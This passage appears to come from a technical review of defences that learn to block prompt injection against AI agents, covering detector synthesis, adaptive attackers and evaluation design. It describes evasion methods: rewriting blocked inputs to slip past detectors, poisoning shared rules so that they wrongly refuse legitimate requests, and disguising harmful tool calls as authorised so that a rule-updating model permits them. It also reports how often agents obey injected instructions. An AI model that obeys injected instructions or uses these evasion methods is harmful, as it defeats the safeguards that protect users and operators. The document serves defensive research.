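When CAITLYN has only indirect signs of an attack, such as unusual network traffic, and no example of the hostile text, the new detector runs in shadow mode. It records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. By default, the detector needs 50 scans within seven days, with no false alarms and at least one confirmed attack, before it can start blocking.

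A bad rule can pass such small tests by luck. A rule that blocks 20% of legitimate requests has a 74% chance of flagging at most one of five harmless samples. One that blocks 1% has a 61% chance of getting through 50 harmless scans without a false alarm. To be 95% confident that a rule blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, an operator must test it on about 3,000 harmless requests and see no false alarms.

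An operator can easily draw 3,000 test requests from stored traffic, but a rule against adding people to channels would still pass if few of those requests involved channels. The test set therefore also needs legitimate requests of the kind the new rule restricts, as in Noor and Jiang's check for over-broad rules.

In CAITLYN's main experiment, the system made 77 attempts to write detectors. It accepted 24 detectors from 18 of those attempts, and the final filter removed 20 of them. The four that remained cut attack success from 77–80% to 39–40% on three agents. Nearly all of the gain came from three of nine families of attack, where success fell from at least 96% to 4% or less. In four other families it stayed at 83% or higher. (The remaining two families never succeeded, even without a defence.)

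Strict checks can also leave a defence with no new detector. In a separate test, *CAITLYN* reports that learning from nine families one at a time raised detection of unseen examples from 16% to 30%, while false alarms stayed at 1.6%. When the system learned from all nine at once, it produced no acceptable detector, because the examples were too varied for one rule to match them all.

Shadow mode also delays protection. If a new attack arrives 20 times a day and succeeds half the time, a seven-day trial allows 70 more successful attacks. During the trial, an operator could require user confirmation whenever the new rule is triggered. But people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought, and an attacker can try to persuade them to approve.

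### Attackers who rewrite blocked inputs

Another test of CAITLYN let the attacker, a language model, read the code of the four new detectors. The attacker started from 113 inputs that CAITLYN had blocked and had five tries to rewrite each one. After each try, it was told only whether CAITLYN had blocked the rewrite. A rewrite had to keep the original target, such as a particular web address. For 50 of the inputs, the detectors matched that target directly, so no valid rewrite could escape. Of the other 63 inputs, 38 escaped.

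The researchers then gave the 38 rewrites to CAITLYN, which wrote one more detector and caught all of them. *CAITLYN* presents this as evidence that continued learning quickly closes such gaps. The evidence is weak because CAITLYN accepts a detector only if it catches every example used to write it, so any detector accepted for the 38 rewrites was bound to catch them. A better test would let the attacker rewrite the inputs again, but the researchers did not report one.

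The extra detector also raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. This would fit an increase from one to five false alarms in 250 harmless inputs, so the true change is uncertain. If each of five more rounds added another 1.6 percentage points, the rate would reach 10%. An attacker could therefore make the defence stricter by repeatedly rewriting inputs, even if every rewrite eventually failed.

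CAITLYN has separate protections for detectors and attack examples that customers share. Sharing is off by default, and submissions must pass automatic tests, a review by another model and an audit by human experts before they reach other customers. These protections are untested. An attacker might submit a fake attack made of ordinary business phrases, and a detector for it could pass the automatic tests if the harmless samples didn't contain those phrases. The human audit would then have to catch it. *CAITLYN* acknowledges that a plausible submission might get past the experts, and that someone who steals an operator's login could bypass the whole process.

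### Approving rules and undoing them

Human approval limits damage only if it applies to the exact rule the reviewer saw. Otherwise an attacker could get a narrow rule approved and then cause the system to broaden it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes tying each approval to specific versions of the rule, context and proposed action, so that a change to any of them cancels the approval. If no qualified reviewer is free before the deadline, the system must wait or stop.

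Zabolotnii tried this in 18 scripted sequences of events. The full policy gave the intended result in all 18, while a version that kept approvals valid after the context or policy changed did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the intended results, so the test checks whether the policy is consistent, not how reliable it is in practice.

Approval takes staff time and slows the response. Reviewing one written rule should take much less than the two hours of human work in a Sangfor retraining round, but a system that writes dozens of rules a day could overwhelm a small team. Reviewing only the rules that affect many users or important actions would reduce the work, but unreviewed narrow rules could still do harm.

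When a bad rule gets through, the operator needs to notice it and restore an earlier version. Suppose a layer handles 1,000 legitimate requests a day and normally refuses 10. A poisoned rule then blocks 64% of membership changes, which make up 10 of the 1,000 requests. Total refusals rise to about 16, but a total that high would occur by chance on about one day in 20. If the log records which rule caused each refusal, the operator can notice the problem much sooner.

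Restoring an old version can also remove good lessons. If the poisoned rule appeared on Monday and the operator discovers it on Friday, restoring the memory from before the rule loses everything the layer learned during the week. Deleting only the bad rule keeps those lessons, but fails if the system has merged the rule into others. The safest method is to restore the earlier memory and repeat the later updates without the suspect episode. This requires complete records and more computation, and the layer has less protection in the meantime. It also can't recover a payment the agent has already made.

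### Rules that no lesson can relax

Fixed rules can keep some actions forbidden whatever the layer learns. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a system in which the owner of some data sets the maximum access that any agent can have. Separate policies for each agent can narrow this access but never widen it. The same principle works for a learning defence:

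> allowed actions = actions the fixed rules allow ∩ actions the learned rules allow

The sign ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. If the fixed rules forbid payments to unapproved recipients, neither accumulated trust nor poisoned memory can permit such a payment.

This protection guards only against learned rules that are too lenient, so it would not have helped SED's users, whose poisoned rule was too strict. An operator could add a second fixed list, of routine actions that learned rules may not block outright but may require the user to confirm. An attack using one of those actions can then succeed if the user confirms it.

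Many layers instead combine all their evidence into one score, so good signs can offset bad ones. In the session example, about three unflagged turns cancel one flag. Zabolotnii argues that such trade-offs are dangerous for mandatory safety conditions. Under a fixed contract, an action goes ahead only if it passes every required check, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wants to change a file. Half were legitimate and half broke a rule, for example by hiding a password in the code. The score added up three warning signals with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and refused an action at 0.6 or above. The weights and threshold came from an example in a vendor's documentation. With these settings, the score allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The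 fixed contract allowed none of these, but Zabolotnii had improved its checks after it missed seven in an earlier run on the same cases.

The example score fails because no single signal is enough to reach the threshold of 0.6. When Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the fixed contract in every case. For signals that are either on or off, he proves that a score and a contract using the same checks always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one warning then causes a refusal. This condition is also necessary if, for each signal, some test case triggers only that signal. A fixed contract therefore has the advantage that a poor choice of weights can't stop a single warning from causing a refusal.

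Neither the fixed contract nor the tuned score can make up for a missing check. Zabolotnii had another company's model write 124 new cases without seeing the checks or the earlier cases. Both methods allowed the same 35 of 79 forbidden changes. After he excluded test errors and cases the checks were never meant to cover, 16 of 62 (26%) still got through.

### How well fixed enforcement withstands attack

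Progent is a defence that checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, outside the agent's own model. Researchers call this out-of-band enforcement, because text that fools the agent doesn't directly change the check. But by default, Progent lets a language model update the rules as the agent works, and that model reads tool results that an attacker may control.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit these updates. Their attack disguised a harmful action as a necessary and already authorised step, so that the updating model would permit it. The agent and the updating model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows average attack success over three runs on part of AgentDojo.

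| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped many attacks, but the adaptive result is hard to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They tried only one adaptive attack, on one weak model, and didn't test an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. They conclude that their results are consistent with out-of-band enforcement being harder to defeat than detection, but that the results don't establish this. Their company builds security tools on this approach, which is a reason to want an independent test.

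The protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. These drawbacks depend largely on which rules the operator chooses. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same enforcement software. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under a policy based on where data came from, and 33.2% under one that attached integrity and confidentiality labels to all information.

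An agent that ignores an injection can make weak rules look strong. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. Its test inserts the harmful tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of tasks and attacks despite the enforcement. A test like this shows what the fixed rules would stop if every learned part of the defence failed.

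### Why comparison with a fixed defence is essential

An updating defence may stop many attacks and still be no better than the fixed defence underneath it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine computer vision defences that adapt to each image while in use, either by cleaning up the image or by adjusting the model. They attacked each defence with methods suited to it, compared its accuracy with that of the fixed model, and repeatedly found no improvement.

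Four of the nine defences were less accurate than their fixed models, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and one was exactly as accurate. The other four were more accurate, but their fixed models had almost no resistance to attack, with accuracies between 0% and 7.7%. The best of those four defences reached 33.7%. All nine took 2 to 518 times as long to run as the fixed models.

A weak test had made one of these defences look useful. The test reused images altered to fool the fixed model, but the attack program returned the original image whenever it failed to fool that model, so most of the test images were unaltered. In Croce and colleagues' version of this test, the adaptive defence scored 60.9% and the fixed model scored 53.9%. When they used a stronger attack that altered every image, the adaptive defence scored 52.2%.

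These results are a good reason to compare every updating defence with a fixed version, using attacks designed for the updating one. They don't show that learning from attacks is useless, because image defences differ from policy memories in many ways and most of these nine didn't retain what they learned from one image to the next.

Replaying old logs can't replace such attacks, because the attackers in a log were responding to a different defence. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, using a simulated game in which defenders choose which software flaws to fix first and an attacker sees their rule before deciding which flaws to exploit. At one level of attack costs, replay favoured fixing flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, but ranking flaws by a score available when they were published worked better once the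 attacker could respond.

At another cost level, replay favoured a model trained to predict which flaws attackers would exploit. Once the attacker could respond, this rule led to higher losses than the published score, and the difference was 11.9% of the losses under the original defence. Retraining the predictor on only the latest round made losses rise and fall from round to round, because the attacker kept moving away from the flaws the predictor had just learned to expect. Combining data from several rounds reduced these swings. The costs in the game are invented, so the study shows that replay can favour the wrong rule but not how often this would happen with AI defences.

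### A test with five versions

An operator can separate the effects of learning by running five versions of the same system.

| Version | What the operator learns from it |
|---|---|
| No defence | How often attacks succeed against the agent alone |
| Fixed defence | How much protection well-written rules give without learning |
| Frozen memory | How much the lessons learned before the test add |
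| Live updating | How much further learning adds |
| Poisoned updating | How much damage an attacker can do through the updates |

The fixed defence should be as good as people can make it, since a weak one would exaggerate the value of learning. The operator must also compare frozen and live memory, because most of SED's gain in one series came from rules it had already learned. In the live and poisoned versions, the layer should learn from its own judge's labels, and the operator should use the true labels only to score the results.

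Each version of the defence needs its own adaptive attackers, with the same number of attempts and full knowledge of how that version works. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the attacker chooses whichever family of attacks works best against each defence. To estimate the uncertainty, the paper resamples the data many times and repeats that choice each time, because the family that looks best in one sample may partly have been lucky.

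Attackers of the poisoned version should also try to increase false refusals, as the attack on SED did, and should have time to build up trust before attacking. When they stop, the operator can measure how long normal service takes to return, then restore an earlier memory and measure that delay as well.

All five versions should handle the same legitimate requests. Replay is more suitable here than for attacks, because most ordinary users don't change their requests to defeat a rule. The set should include both typical traffic and legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, with separate results for each. It also has to be large, because reliably distinguishing a false refusal rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent requests per version.

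Requests that share a memory are not independent, because one bad rule can affect many of them. If a run has m requests whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n requests in total are worth only about

> n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs of 100 requests and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 requests are worth about 92. Adding requests to the same ten runs could never raise this above 100, so the operator needs more runs, each with a newly learned memory. This makes the test expensive, particularly if people have to check the labels.

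The operator also has to repeat the test after changing the agent's model. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a written warning lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B obeyed injected instructions from 86% to 55%. The same warning made no significant difference to the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which obeyed 67% of the time without it and 65% with it.
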